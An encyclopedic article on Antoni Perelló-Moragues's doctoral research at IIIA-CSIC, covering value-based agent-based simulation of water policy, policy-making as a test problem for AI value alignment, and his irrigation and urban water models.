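# Antoni Perelló-Moragues: doctoral research at IIIA-CSIC on simulating public policy through values

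## Education, doctorate and career on record

Antoni Perelló-Moragues is a computer scientist whose published research uses agent-based simulation to study public policy. An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many simulated individuals act by their own rules, so that a researcher can observe the combined effect of their choices. Perelló-Moragues applied the method mainly to water, for instance to how farmers adopt new irrigation systems and how households respond to their water bills. The models give unusual weight to values, the standards by which people judge a situation and decide what to do. The same interest led to several artificial intelligence publications on how to make autonomous systems follow values that people have chosen.

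Perelló-Moragues received a doctorate from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in 2020, after research at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC), which is part of the Spanish National Research Council and located on the university's campus. The first name appears in print as Antoni, Antonio and Toni. No record of an earlier degree or a present post is readily available. The latest dated document is a journal article from August 2022, which lists the University of Girona as the affiliation.

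### The industrial doctorate

Perelló Moragues (2020) submitted *A value-based approach to agent-based simulation for policy assessment* for a PhD in Computer Science, in the artificial intelligence research line. Pablo Noriega, a researcher at IIIA-CSIC, was the adviser. Sergi Robles was the tutor, and Perelló Moragues thanks Robles in the acknowledgements for guidance through "the administrative maze". The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctorates and their advisers, gives the same university, year and adviser in its entry *Antonio Perello-Moragues*, and lists no doctoral students.

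The Catalan government's Industrial Doctorates Plan supported the work under grant 2016 DI 043. The water company Aqualia, IIIA-CSIC and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona shared the project. Candidates in a Catalan industrial doctorate work towards an ordinary doctoral degree, but on a problem that matters to a company, which takes part alongside academic partners. Joana Tobella, director of innovation at the utility Aigües de Barcelona, told the programme's website, Doctorats Industrials, that her company has taken part since 2013, mainly because the scheme gives it one person who spends three years on a single challenge, with universities and research centres contributing. The company hopes for results it can use.

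Aqualia seems to have given Perelló Moragues more freedom than that description suggests. He thanks eight of its staff by name, and thanks the company for the freedom to do research and for technical support on request. The thesis is consistent with this, since it proposes a general way of modelling policy and tries it out on water, rather than offering a tool for one firm's network. Aqualia did have an interest in the subject, as the thesis's urban simulation includes a water utility that pushes for its own policies.

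The thesis opens with a puzzle from Spanish farming that helps explain how a doctorate with a water company came to be about values. Public subsidies encouraged farming communities to replace their old irrigation with pressurised networks and drip pipes. Some communities accepted, but others refused outright, citing tradition, self-management or even aesthetics. A model in which farmers care only about income does not easily explain the refusals, and Perelló Moragues concluded that a simulation meant to help policy-makers has to represent what the people affected by a policy value.

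The earlier dates of the doctorate are less certain than its end. The grant was probably awarded in 2016, judging by its number. IIIA-CSIC's *Past Personnel* page lists "Toni Perelló" as a PhD student with the year 2019, unexplained. That may be the year the funding ended, with the thesis following in 2020.

After the doctorate, Perelló-Moragues's listed affiliation moves to Girona. *Modelling Domestic Water Use in Metropolitan Areas Using Socio-Cognitive Agents* (Perello-Moragues, Poch and colleagues, 2021), published on 8 April 2021, lists Perelló-Moragues under both IIIA-CSIC and LEQUIA, a research group in the University of Girona's Institute of the Environment. *Agent-based modelling to simulate the socio-economic effects...* (Vidal Lamolla, Popartan and colleagues, 2022), an article on household water tariffs that went online on 17 August 2022, lists only LEQUIA. These affiliations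 do not establish whether Perelló-Moragues held a post in Girona, or what kind.

### The ideas behind the work

For Perelló Moragues, an agent is an entity that perceives its surroundings and acts on its own, following some internal model of rationality. A modeller gives each agent a few attributes and possible actions, places the agents in a shared environment and lets them act over many time steps. Each action can change the environment, and the other agents then respond to it. The thesis uses a citizen as an example. A whole person is far too complex to model, so for water policy the modeller represents the citizen only as a water user. The modeller describes that user formally as a set of attributes (income, environmental values) and actions (using water, adopting a conservation practice), then codes the description in a simulation platform such as NetLogo and runs it.

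Building a model means leaving things out, and the choice of what to keep is partly a moral one. In an example from the thesis, a policy-maker who does not hold environmental protection as a value will leave nutrient pollution out of the model. Simulations built on that model then cannot show any nutrient pollution, however polluted the real river becomes.

Critics of social simulation object that modellers choose assumptions to fit the data they already have, and do not validate them properly. Perelló Moragues concedes much of this, treating prediction in policy domains as practically impossible in the thesis, and defends the method on other grounds. An unexpected result can prompt the researcher to ask why it happened and whether it makes sense. Building the model also teaches the researcher about the problem, because every gap has to be filled with an explicit assumption. This defence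 limits what one can conclude from the water simulations, which can show that a mechanism would produce a certain pattern but are much weaker evidence of what a particular town will do.

The notion of value comes from psychology, chiefly from Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky defined values as beliefs about desirable goals that motivate action. Values hold across situations and guide how people choose and evaluate actions, policies, people and events. People also rank their values, which affects how they act. Two people may both care about security and freedom but act differently because they rank them differently.

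Schwartz's theory of basic values sorts values into ten groups: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranged the groups in a circle, with those that people commonly hold together side by side and those that conflict opposite one another. Power, the pursuit of status and control over people and resources, is opposite universalism, the concern for the welfare of all people and for nature. A later version divides the same circle into nineteen groups.

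Schwartz's theory is practical for modelling. Values are largely stable and change only under singular events, so a simulated person can reasonably keep the same ones through a whole run. The set of values is also finite, and Schwartz found it consistent across cultures. Perelló Moragues considered alternatives such as Abraham Maslow's pyramid of needs, in which people attend to higher needs only after meeting lower ones. The evidence does not support that strict order, whereas Schwartz's theory has substantial empirical support.

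Schwartz's list describes what motivates individuals, but policy also involves other values. Eva Witesman and Lawrence Walters, who study public administration, found that the list lacked values that public servants are likely to invoke when deciding for a whole society, so they split universalism into six groups. Perelló Moragues accordingly separates motivational values, such as achievement or wealth, which explain how an agent behaves, from social values, such as equity or privacy, which people use to judge the condition of society as a whole. The thesis does not commit to any one list because scholars have not agreed on one.

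A norm is a rule that governs behaviour by changing which actions are allowed or what they lead to. A ban on watering gardens removes an allowed action. A tax on sugary drinks, which the thesis gives as an example of public policy, keeps the purchase legal but makes it more expensive. Psychologists sometimes use "norm" for a habit a person has internalised, a usage the thesis also mentions, but in the work on alignment, norms are rules imposed on agents from outside.

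Perello-Moragues and Noriega (2019) address the value alignment problem in *A Playground for the Value Alignment Problem*. They describe it as the study of how the autonomy of artificial entities may become "provably aligned with certain moral values". To prove alignment, someone must be able to state the value precisely enough to check the system against it. A designer's good intentions or a system's good behaviour so far would not be enough.

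The last of these ideas is the socio-cognitive technical system, which Noriega and other colleagues had worked out separately. It is a shared, rule-governed online or simulated space in which autonomous agents, human or artificial, interact. The space contains only a fixed range of things relevant to its purpose, and it is in one definite state at any moment. Noriega and colleagues describe such a system in three parts: the relevant part of the world, the institutional rules, and the technology that implements the rules. An attempted action changes the state of the world if and only if it complies with the rules and the technology can process it. For example, if a simulated household applies for help with its water bill, the bill falls only if the rules entitle the household to help and the program contains a procedure for granting it.

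An action outside the rules has no effect, so a modeller who wants to study people dodging a water tariff has to include dodging in the system as a possible action with its own consequences. The strict division between agents and space is still useful because it lets a researcher examine separately what an agent values and which values the rules of the space protect, since the two can easily differ.

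### Publications and collaborators

Noriega is a co-author of all eight publications and communications listed in the thesis, and of the two later water articles. The earliest of the eight is a 2018 workshop paper, *Value-driven policy-making as a socio-cognitive technical system*. Perelló-Moragues and Noriega wrote it with Julian Padget and Harko Verhagen for a meeting at AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems. It sketched the main elements of the policy framework that the thesis later set out in full. In the thesis, Perelló-Moragues also thanks Padget and Verhagen for their comments on the work more generally. A related chapter by Perelló-Moragues and Noriega, *Using Agent-Based Simulation to Understand the Role of Values in Policy-Making*, appeared in 2020, according to *GOAL 06*, IIIA-CSIC's list of its publications on water. Verhagen co-edited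 the volume.

The research on water owes most to Manel Poch of LEQUIA, whom Perelló-Moragues calls "virtually a co-adviser" in his thesis. Poch, Noriega and Perelló-Moragues published their study of irrigation communities in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* in 2019. Its model uses a single value, economic profit. Perelló-Moragues says in the thesis that the article did not strongly emphasise the elements of the framework, although the modelling followed the framework's guidelines and helped shape it. Alexandra Popartan, also of LEQUIA, joined the three for *Modelling policy shift advocacy*, a 2019 workshop paper on political actors who campaign over urban water. In its model, agents have several values and can disagree about policy.

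Artificial intelligence became a subject of the research in its own right in 2019. The "Playground" paper developed and formalised the elements from the 2018 sketch and proposed simulating policy-making as a test problem for value alignment. This was a fairly short step, because a government that enacts a policy builds values into the rules people live under, and the designer of a multiagent system does something similar for software.

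Two collaborations from the same year were more mathematical. Carles Sierra, Nardine Osman and Jordi Sabater-Mir worked with Noriega and Perelló-Moragues on *Value alignment: A formal approach*, which measures how well a norm serves a value. Juan Carlos Teze and Lluís Godo joined the same pair for *Practical reasoning using values*, a journal article on arguments that appeal to a hierarchy of values. Perelló-Moragues is the last of five authors on the first paper and the second of four on the second. The thesis discusses both under future work, as formalisms based on its conceptual framework. Neither formalism should be credited to Perelló-Moragues alone, and the thesis does not do so.

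Perelló-Moragues, Noriega, Popartan and Poch also wrote about the ethics of the simulations themselves in *On Three Ethical Aspects Involved in Using Agent-Based Social Simulation for Policy-Making*, a paper for the 2019 Social Simulation Conference published in 2021. They worry that officials may use a policy model as a black box, without knowing its assumptions, and that a model can entrench one view of a problem and discourage others. In the worst case, decision-makers hand over their responsibility to the tool. The paper makes designers responsible for telling users about a model's limits, and recommends models with explicit values because these help to show whether a policy is good as well as effective.

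The two articles that followed the doctorate were again about water. David Saurí, a geographer at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, joined the group from Girona and IIIA-CSIC for the first, on domestic use in metropolitan Barcelona. Perelló-Moragues is the third of seven authors on the second, on water prices that vary with the time of day. Its first author, Pol Vidal Lamolla, had their own industrial doctorate grant. Vidal Lamolla and colleagues used the four value profiles from Perelló-Moragues's earlier work to determine how a simulated household reacts to its bill.

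## Policy-making as a test problem for value alignment

In *A Playground for the Value Alignment Problem*, Perelló-Moragues and Noriega accept that public fear of AI may be justified, but they want researchers to look past the "Frankenstein/Terminator image" to the dangers specific to AI. They focus on autonomy because a system that decides for itself what to do may act against the values of the people around it. They also consider the work urgent because people fear losing control of AI before fully understanding it.

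Perelló-Moragues and Noriega distinguish three strategies for dealing with the dangers of AI. The first is to teach practitioners ethics and a sense of responsibility, as other professions do, which is the aim of the many manifestos for "human-centred" or "responsible" AI. The second uses laws, standards and certification to identify particular risks and decide who must prevent or repair them. The third is technical and uses AI to solve the problems that AI causes, for example by building systems whose behaviour is provably aligned with a set of values. They pursue this third strategy, though they doubt that anyone will solve the value alignment problem for every autonomous system. They hope to find a narrower class of systems where designers can build in values and eventually prove that they have done so.

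### Why policy-making

Value alignment is a broad problem, and progress is hard to judge when every group studies a different part of it. Chess once gave machine-reasoning researchers a common task, and RoboCup, a football competition for robots, did the same for robotics. Perelló-Moragues and Noriega proposed simulating public policy as a common task for research on values.

Their main reason is that policy-making separates two problems that are easy to confuse. A policy-maker's values go into the rules, such as a tariff that protects poor households, while the people living under the rules act on their own values. Designers of autonomous systems can likewise build values into an individual agent or into the environment that governs many agents. A simulation lets a researcher change the values in one and keep those in the other fixed.

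An earlier toy model shows how the separation works. *Using Agent-Based Simulation to understand the role of values in policy-making*, which Perello-Moragues and Noriega presented at the 2018 Social Simulation Conference, simulates thirty years in a community of farmers who share a river. "Productivist" farmers care about money and about getting enough water for their crops. "Environmentalist" farmers care somewhat about money but also about the river's flow, and they always obey limits on water use.

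In one experiment, half the farmers were of each type and the policy varied. A permissive policy allowed 10,000 cubic metres of water per hectare a year and let farms expand. A strict policy allowed 1,000 cubic metres and banned expansion. Average income rose faster under the permissive policy, but the river repeatedly fell below the recommended flow. Farmers' incomes differed less under the strict policy.

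The other experiment kept the permissive policy and varied the mix of farmers. In an all-environmentalist community, nearly half were happy despite the lax rules, because they chose to take little water. Adding productivists made the environmentalists unhappy, since the productivists used more water and enlarged their farms. An all-productivist community did not reach full happiness even under loose limits, because its growing farms needed more water than the river could supply.

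The modellers programmed these reactions into the simulated farmers, so the results are weak evidence about real farming, but they show why the separation is useful for alignment. A researcher who saw only the healthy river in the all-environmentalist community might credit the rules for it, when the cause was the farmers' own restraint.

### From a general framework to a challenge

The 2019 paper turns this approach into a set of definitions. Perello-Moragues and Noriega define a policy as a tuple, an ordered list of parts, written P = ⟨D, V, Π, S⟩:

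- D is the policy domain, the part of reality that the policy should improve. For urban water, it includes households, tariffs and utility companies, along with a finite set of variables that describe the state of the world at any moment. It also includes the existing rules, the roles that agents can play, and templates for adding new rules.
- V is the set of values. It comes with conventions for judging how well a state of the world satisfies a value, which of two states is better, and how much an action contributes to a value.
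- Π is the policy-schema, the core of the proposal, which consists of means and ends. The means are instruments that influence behaviour, and the ends are the improvements that the policy-maker expects, expressed as indicators.
- S is the population of stakeholders. Each has a set of possible actions, some values, and a "mindframe", which covers the beliefs, resources and personality that go into a decision.

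A value-driven policy simulator has three further parts: a metamodel, a software platform and an environment in which to run simulations. The metamodel is a template for policy models, each of which needs a domain, values, a policy-schema and stakeholders. Once the modeller has filled these in and run the program, researchers can judge the simulated world by the chosen values.

The metamodel covers any public policy, which is too broad for a shared test, so Perelló-Moragues and Noriega narrow it in two steps. A "landmark class" restricts the metamodel to one domain, such as urban water use. Modellers then need to represent only the values, actions and rules that matter in that domain, and they must define every value as a combination of measurable indicators. Two teams could still define fairness differently, so a "challenge" specifies which indicators stand for each value and how to combine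 the values when they conflict.

The paper also lists what a challenge would need: a working simulator, a data set, a core set of tools, and "game rules" that set standard experimental scenarios. Researchers would use this test bed to try out policies or new agent designs. Perello-Moragues and Noriega recommended starting with water, where they already had two modest models, one of irrigation and one of urban water politics.

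### From social justice to a water meter

The framework depends on turning an abstract value into something a simulation can measure. In their paper on the ethics of policy simulation, Noriega and colleagues show how to do this for social justice in a city's water service.

They begin with Witesman's definition, which is about protecting disadvantaged people in society, and interpret it as two aims, redistributing wealth and providing equal opportunities. For water, they take redistribution to mean treating people according to their water needs and sharing costs and benefits accordingly, and equal opportunities to mean protecting everyone's access to water supply and sanitation.

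The modeller next chooses indicators. One indicator for redistribution is the share of a household's income spent on utilities, and one for equal opportunities is the percentage of households that use less than 100 litres per person per day. The modeller then looks for instruments that could change these numbers. A subsidy can lower the bills of vulnerable households, while higher tariffs for large and industrial users help pay for the service. A digital meter can send an alert when a household uses abnormally little water, which may be a sign that it cannot afford more.

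The procedure is iterative because instruments often involve variables that the model does not yet contain. A subsidy for poor households, for instance, requires the model to record income. The modeller adds the missing variables to the list of indicators, checks which instruments affect them, and repeats the process until nothing new appears.

The same device can serve different values. In the "Playground" paper, Perelló-Moragues and Noriega suggest a smart meter that blocks the supply when use is abnormally high, to guarantee a safe supply for the city. A meter serving another value could use identical hardware and differ only in its indicator and the rule attached to it.

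Indicators can also mislead. If a campaign persuades households to use only 95 litres per person, the equal-opportunities indicator gets worse even though nobody has lost access to water. A modeller who sees only that indicator cannot tell whether people are choosing to save water or struggling to get enough. Translating values into indicators is the central method of the thesis, but Perelló Moragues acknowledges that any such translation is bound to attract strong disagreement.

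### Two assumptions about values

The landmark class rests on two assumptions that many philosophers would dispute. The first is consequentialism, which here means that an action serves a value only through its effects on the state of the world. The second is commensurability, which means that an agent can weigh different values against one another. Perello-Moragues and Noriega call both assumptions "non-essential" and say they suit agent-based simulation.

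Consequentialism makes values computable. If water conservation means fewer litres per person, a program can compare any two states of the simulated city and determine which is better. It can also evaluate an action by comparing the states that different actions would produce. The authors defend the assumption by limiting its scope. They ask only whether an action promotes a value that someone has already defined, and do not claim to settle what a value really is.

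This is reasonable for a test problem, but it leaves out values about how people act rather than what results. Someone may believe that a utility should never cut off a family's water without warning, even if doing so would save water for everyone else. A modeller could count such disconnections and use the count as an indicator, but a large enough saving elsewhere could then outweigh them, which is what the person objects to.

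Perelló-Moragues and Noriega changed their position on commensurability. In the 2018 paper, they wrote that values are incommensurable and cannot be compared directly, and their framework did not require any way of adding them up. By 2019 they had adopted commensurability as a working assumption, arguing that people do make decisions when their values conflict, so values must be at least "cognitively commensurable".

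That argument works better for individuals than for a whole society. A household that pays extra for a water-saving shower has in some sense weighed money against the environment, and a simulated household can do the same. But this does not show that there is a correct way to weigh one household's bill against another's concern for the river. Someone has to make a political decision about those weights.

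Noriega and colleagues soften the assumption by noting that an agent need not calculate a single score. It can "satisfice", the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. The thesis goes further in criticising the usual alternative, a utility function that assigns a number to every outcome. Perelló Moragues notes that such functions suit values like efficiency, which are easy to express as numbers, much better than values like honesty or social justice. Modellers who use them also tend to assume that all agents understand a value the same way and differ only in how much weight they give it.

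The toy farming model reported income and river flow separately, with no overall score, and the authors suggested that rival factions could use the results to negotiate a limit on water use. This is probably closer to how policy-making works, but the organisers of a challenge could not use separate results to decide which entry had won.

### Ethical concerns at three levels

Noriega and colleagues separate the ethical concerns about policy simulation into three levels and offer guidelines for each.

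In the policy model, the main concern is which values to include and how. Under the guidelines, modellers identify the relevant values, choose variables to represent them, and find the actions and events that change those variables. They should then be able to assess whether a policy achieves its declared aims and whether it is good by the values of the people it affects.

The simulator's designers have to support its responsible use. The requirements fall under three headings from earlier work on "conscientious design". Thoroughness covers technical qualities such as reliability and a suitable level of abstraction. Mindfulness covers the needs of users and the interests of everyone with a stake in the policy, and includes stating disclaimers and justifying assumptions. Responsibility covers the system's place in the wider world, including whether outsiders can audit it and whether the model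 is robust enough for someone to defend its results at a public hearing.

The last level is officials' use of the simulator. They should know its limits and likely impact, and be clear about why they are using it. Understanding a problem requires a model that represents it faithfully, and monitoring a policy also requires accurate predictions. In a negotiation, a simulation's persuasive appeal matters too, and officials should be aware of that.

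The guidelines are sensible, but they are mostly questions for people to ask themselves. The authors illustrate them with the water example and do not report a trial with real policy-makers, so it is unclear how much difference the guidelines would make under political pressure.

### What became of the proposal

Noriega continued this line of research with Enric Plaza, another researcher at IIIA-CSIC. In *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design* (2022), they again present policy simulation as a way to study value alignment, and credit Perelló-Moragues's thesis with developing some of the underlying intuitions. They use "provably aligned" in a relaxed sense, which requires an objective way to measure how far a system's behaviour is consistent with given values, but not a mathematical proof.

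They propose three tests for a policy. Effectiveness is how far it achieves the goals its stakeholders agreed on, for example a 15% cut in domestic water use over five years. Adequacy concerns the choice of means, including their side effects, and helps decide between policies that work equally well. Acceptability is how well the policy fits each stakeholder's values. The "Playground" paper had already distinguished effective policies from good ones, so the main addition is adequacy.

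Noriega, Poch and Donaire (2025), in *Sandboxing Sustainable Tourism*, apply the same tests to a tourist destination and give a formula for effectiveness:

σₑ(Π) = Σᵢ G(sᵢ, tᵢ) · ωᵢ

Π is a policy intervention, a set of instruments together with the criteria for judging them. For each value i, sᵢ is the score in the simulation and tᵢ is the target. The function G measures how close the score comes to the target, and ωᵢ is the value's weight, its share of the total importance. Suppose G is 0.9 for saving water and 0.2 for protecting jobs. If saving water is three times as important, the policy's effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.73. If protecting jobs is three times as important, it falls to about 0.38. The simulated outcome is the same in both cases, so the policy's effectiveness depends heavily on the weights, which the stakeholders must agree on beforehand.

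Noriega and colleagues use acceptability to show the disagreements that a single score hides. In their example, a policy requires three-star hotels to install water-saving devices, which pleases tourists who care about sustainability but lowers the hotel owners' return on investment. The proposed simulation has fifteen types of stakeholder, including several kinds of tourist, hotel owner and resident, and each type judges the policy by its own values. Noriega and colleagues offer the design as an illustration and a blueprint, and say that modelling an actual destination would require much more detail.

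Noriega et al. make the alignment problem manageable in another way, by limiting it to online institutions, which are regulated online spaces where human and artificial agents interact. In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, a later paper that cites work from 2025, Noriega and Plaza place policy simulation within a broader research programme with four settings. Policy simulation is the experimental setting, where researchers can test different ways of building values into a system. The other three are designing online systems that coordinate many agents, designing individual agents that act on values, and governing autonomous systems in the real world.

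The same paper offers a partial answer to the objection about consequentialism. Noriega and Plaza allow designers to represent a value by indicators with targets and also by "critical states", which are conditions that must always hold or must never occur. A ban on disconnecting families without warning could be one such condition, and no saving elsewhere would then make up for breaking it. Designers would still need to decide which values deserve this protection and what to do when two such conditions conflict.

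Nobody appears to have built the public challenge that the 2019 paper called for. Noriega and Plaza's two papers and the tourism paper describe designs and methods, but none reports a shared simulator with a standard data set and game rules. In *Four Settings*, Noriega and Plaza still write that their settings "might be developed" into paradigmatic problems for the field.

This is difficult, perhaps partly because people who disagree about water policy, unlike chess players, often disagree about what counts as success. The organisers of a challenge could settle this by fixing the indicators and weights in advance. Entrants would then compete to satisfy that particular definition of the values, and a high score would not show that the definition was good.

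## Three simulations of water policy

The three water models that Perelló-Moragues built with colleagues differ in how much real data they use. The irrigation model uses a farm survey and decades of records, while the model of urban water politics is a prototype that nobody has compared with real events. The model of household water use in Barcelona falls between the two. In all three, the values of the simulated people are largely the modellers' assumptions.

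### Irrigation communities in Murcia

Perelló Moragues, Noriega and Poch (2019), in *Modelling contingent technology adoption in farming irrigation communities*, studied how Spanish farming communities modernise their irrigation. Traditional systems carry water through open channels and ditches, and only about 40% of it reaches the crops. Pressurised pipes with drip or sprinkler irrigation raise this to about 75%. The farmers in an irrigation community share a right to water and a common network. Each farmer can decide whether to buy modern equipment only after the community has voted to rebuild the network, with votes in proportion to each farmer's land.

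Perelló Moragues sets out the rules in full in the thesis. Each simulated farmer has a farm of a certain size, an age, some capital, perhaps a private well, and some reluctance to change crops. Every year, the farmer compares last year's net income, R, with the net income, E, that the same farm would have earned with modern irrigation. If E is at least as high as R, the farmer's disposition to modernise is

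d = 1 − γ · R/E

where γ measures risk aversion and any negative result counts as zero. Before the vote, farmers average their dispositions with those of neighbours within four kilometres, and larger farms count for more. Small and large farms do not influence each other. The result is the probability that an undecided or opposed farmer becomes a supporter that year, and supporters can also change their minds. The project passes once supporters hold more than half the votes.

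The second stage uses the same formula with a higher γ, because farmers are now spending their own money on their own plots. Farmers who have not yet modernised can also imitate profitable neighbours who have, using those neighbours' average income per hectare to estimate E. A separate risk aversion applies to imitation, and it falls each year as the technology becomes more familiar.

A farmer who earns €8,000 and expects €10,000 with modern irrigation has a disposition of 0.6 in the vote, where γ is 0.5, but only about 0.13 when the farmer has to invest, where γ is 1.085. A farmer who expects no gain still has a disposition of 0.5 in the vote, before any influence from neighbours. Farmers invest only if they expect their income to rise by more than 8.5%.

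The modellers used Alhama de Murcia, a community of 2,317 members and 5,906 hectares, for the collective stage. It stayed out of a regional modernisation plan in 1981 and decided to modernise in 2000. The simulation follows 440 farmers from 1979 to 2010, with 300 runs per experiment. Support for modernisation rises between 1985 and 1990, and rises slightly higher between 1995 and 2005. In both periods, the community received more water at lower prices, so farmers could switch to more valuable crops that need more water, such as grapes.

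The refusal of 1981 comes before the first rise, and the real decision of 2000 falls within the second. This match is encouraging, but it rests on only two decisions, and the modellers chose γ to fit what they had observed. They also lacked data on individual farmers in Alhama, so they generated most of the farmers' attributes from a survey of nearby Campo de Cartagena.

Campo de Cartagena provides a better test of the individual stage. Francisco Alcón had collected detailed data on 360 of its 3,237 farmers, and there was a record of how adoption spread between 1975 and 2005. The simulated curve closely follows the real S-shaped one. The modellers had tried different risk settings against this curve, so the overall fit is weak evidence. However, adoption nearly stops in 1981–1984 and 1987–1994 in both the simulation and the record. Those were years of low water allocations, and a constant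 risk setting could not have produced the pauses by itself.

The results are sensitive to the risk settings. If γ is 0.85 instead of 1.085, many farmers adopt at the start and the adoption curve looks quite different. Without social contact, only about 70% of farmers eventually adopt. Perelló-Moragues therefore suggests that promoters who appeal to profit should approach opinion leaders first, at least in market-driven communities that are short of water.

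Farmers with plenty of water can already grow the crop that needs the most water, so adopting modern equipment only adds to their costs. Farmers with very little water cannot earn enough from the improvement to pay for it. A subsidy would probably have the most effect on farmers between these extremes, who could save enough water to move to a better crop.

The most important result for policy is that modernisation saves little water. Perelló Moragues compared the normal run for Campo de Cartagena with one in which no farmer ever modernised and another in which every farmer had modernised from the start. Average water use per hectare was almost identical in all three. Modernisation did raise water productivity, the income from each cubic metre, because farmers used the water they saved to grow more profitable crops. This outcome would please a government that measures success by the number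 of modernised farms, but not one that wants more water left in the river. Perelló Moragues notes that saving water would probably require further measures, such as revised allocations and tariffs.

The thesis is clear about where its inputs come from. Crop yields, prices, weather and water allocations come from published sources, while farm sizes and the use of private wells come from Alcón's survey. The modellers also used the survey to infer farmers' reluctance to change crops, based on whether they would grow a very risky but potentially very profitable product. Experts estimated the costs, including €3,500 per hectare for individual equipment. The modellers set all four risk parameters themselves.

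The modellers also assumed that farmers care only about profit. This is plausible in a dry region with market-oriented farming, but it means the model can't explain the refusals described at the start of the thesis. Perelló-Moragues calls the model predictive under the conditions studied. That seems too strong, since the thesis reports no test on a community or period that the modellers hadn't used to fit the model.

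### Political pressure over urban water

The policy in the irrigation model stays the same however the farmers respond. *Modelling policy shift advocacy* (Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) lets the simulated population change the policy. It introduces "policy-influencers", simulated actors such as parties or campaign groups that observe collective results and press for a different policy. The idea is that most citizens do not have time to study a city's water accounts, so they rely on organisations that share their values.

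The first version has two influencers and 200 households. In one run, wealthy environmentalists gradually replace the poorest residents of a neighbourhood. The newcomers use less water, so the utility collects less money and can no longer cover its costs. One influencer responds by campaigning to abolish the social aid that lowers vulnerable households' bills. The campaign attracts 10–20% of households for about two years, then fades as people with other values move in.

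In the thesis, Perelló-Moragues expanded this to six influencers and labelled the three parties only by initials. "Competence" here mainly means that water fees cover the cost of the service, and "control" means public participation in the utility.

| Influencer | Values | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Municipality | Water security, competence, control, citizen involvement | Change tariffs, cap water use, run awareness campaigns |
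| Water utility | Competence, efficiency | Raise tariffs, run awareness campaigns |
| Social movement | Citizen involvement, social justice, control | Refuse to pay bills, public management, social aid, lower tariffs, no shut-offs |
| Party "NL" | Competence | More private participation, no social aid |
| Party "SL" | Competence, social justice | Raise or lower tariffs, social aid |
| Party "S" | Control, social justice | Public management, no shut-offs, refuse to pay bills, lower tariffs |

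The model simulates 100 households over ten years in monthly steps. Self-centred households value only competence. Conservative households also value efficiency and water security, while universalist households value control, social justice and citizen involvement.

A household judges the service at home by how much water it receives and how much of its income goes on the bill. It judges the wider situation by a weighted average of the influencers' satisfaction. Each weight is the number of values the household and the influencer share, divided by the number that at least one of them holds. A universalist household therefore gives the social movement a weight of 1 and the utility a weight of 0.

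Households look for a political demand to support when their satisfaction falls below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is satisfaction with the service for self-centred households, satisfaction with politics for universalist ones, and a combination of the two for conservative ones. A demand is acceptable if the household holds at least half of the values the influencer uses to promote it. Each household can support only one demand at a time. The municipality can change tariffs with more than 40% support and ban shutting off water with more than 20%. A mass refusal to pay needs more than 50%.

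One scenario in the thesis simulates an economic crisis. Half the households are universalist, a quarter are self-centred and a quarter are conservative. Perelló-Moragues reduces household incomes to 25% of their usual level and allows social aid and water shut-offs from the start.

Water use falls from 320 to 140 litres per person per day in the first year. More than half of households receive social aid, but on average 10% still have their water shut off. Cost recovery, the share of the service's costs that fees cover, varies between about 75% and 90% as households struggle to pay. The utility pushes for higher tariffs, and party NL pushes for more private participation. The universalist households support the social movement's call to stop paying. None of these groups prevails, and most households remain dissatisfied.

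This seemingly realistic political deadlock occurs because the refusal to pay has exactly 50% support and needs more than 50% to go ahead. One more universalist household would probably have been enough to start it. In a scenario where every household is universalist, the refusal goes ahead and cost recovery falls to zero. The refusal ends only after tariffs have fallen to a level that covers about 35% of costs.

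The one-demand rule also affects the outcome. Party S calls for a ban on shut-offs, which needs only 20% support and appeals to values that universalist households hold, but the ban fails because those households are all supporting the refusal to pay. Real citizens could easily support both. Perelló Moragues recognises part of the problem and suggests that influencers should learn to switch to smaller demands when an ambitious one fails.

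The crisis suggests that social aid may improve the utility's finances, because a household that pays a reduced bill contributes more than one that pays nothing. This idea depends less on these details, but whether it holds in a particular city depends on how many of the households receiving aid would otherwise have stopped paying.

Household sizes and incomes come from statistics for one Barcelona district, and the tariffs are those of the city's utility. Most of the political part is assumed, including the value profiles, the satisfaction threshold and the support needed for each demand. The model also assigns incomes without regard to values. Perelló-Moragues says that the model is not validated and calls the simulations "purely hypothetical experiments". He suggests that election results might help estimate the value profiles, since Schwartz and others have linked values to voting in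 Italy, but someone would first have to study that link in Spain.

### Household water use in metropolitan Barcelona

In their 2021 article, Perello-Moragues and colleagues left out the political actors and concentrated on how households come to use less water. Unlike the political model, this one includes types of housing, gardens and swimming pools, population growth, and influence between households. It simulates 300 households for 15 years, with 30 runs per scenario. The only policies are water tariffs that charge heavy users more and water-saving requirements for new households.

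Households differ in why they save water and how they prefer to do it:

- "Clients" want to save money and prefer new appliances to new habits.
- "Techno-solutionists" also want to save money and consider only appliances, although they may copy their neighbours' habits.
- "Committed" households want to save water and are equally open to appliances and habits.
- "Environmentalists" want to save water and consider only habits.

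Each household has links to four others on average, and pays more attention to those with the same type of housing or the same profile.

In the baseline scenario, average use falls to nearly 130 litres per person per day. Households in dense housing end at about 120 litres. Those in detached houses and similar homes average about 230, with summer peaks of 530 because of their gardens. Shorter showers are the most popular new habit, and cheap fittings such as tap aerators spread widely. Few households buy a dishwasher or a new washing machine, because the savings on water do not justify the price.

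Social influence lowers water use in the model. Without it, households still use about 140 litres per person per day at the end of the simulation. With social influence and households that are better at finding habits and technologies that suit them, use falls to 120 litres, but households adopt fewer new technologies. Good habits are free and spread quickly, so households become satisfied with their water use before they consider buying anything. A city that promotes both good habits and efficient appliances might therefore find that promoting the habits makes people less likely to buy the appliances.

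The other two scenarios change the population. One brings in smaller households with higher water prices and more environmental awareness, and the other brings in larger households with cheaper water. In all three scenarios, water use per person falls but total use rises as the population grows. These results agree with conventional models of water demand.

The researchers calibrated the model against statistics from an earlier study of household water use. It reproduces the finding that people in larger households use less water each, and the large difference in water use between flats and houses with gardens. But these patterns follow almost directly from how the model is built, because household members share laundry, dishwashing and cleaning, and only the less dense types of housing have gardens. A model without values could probably reproduce both patterns.

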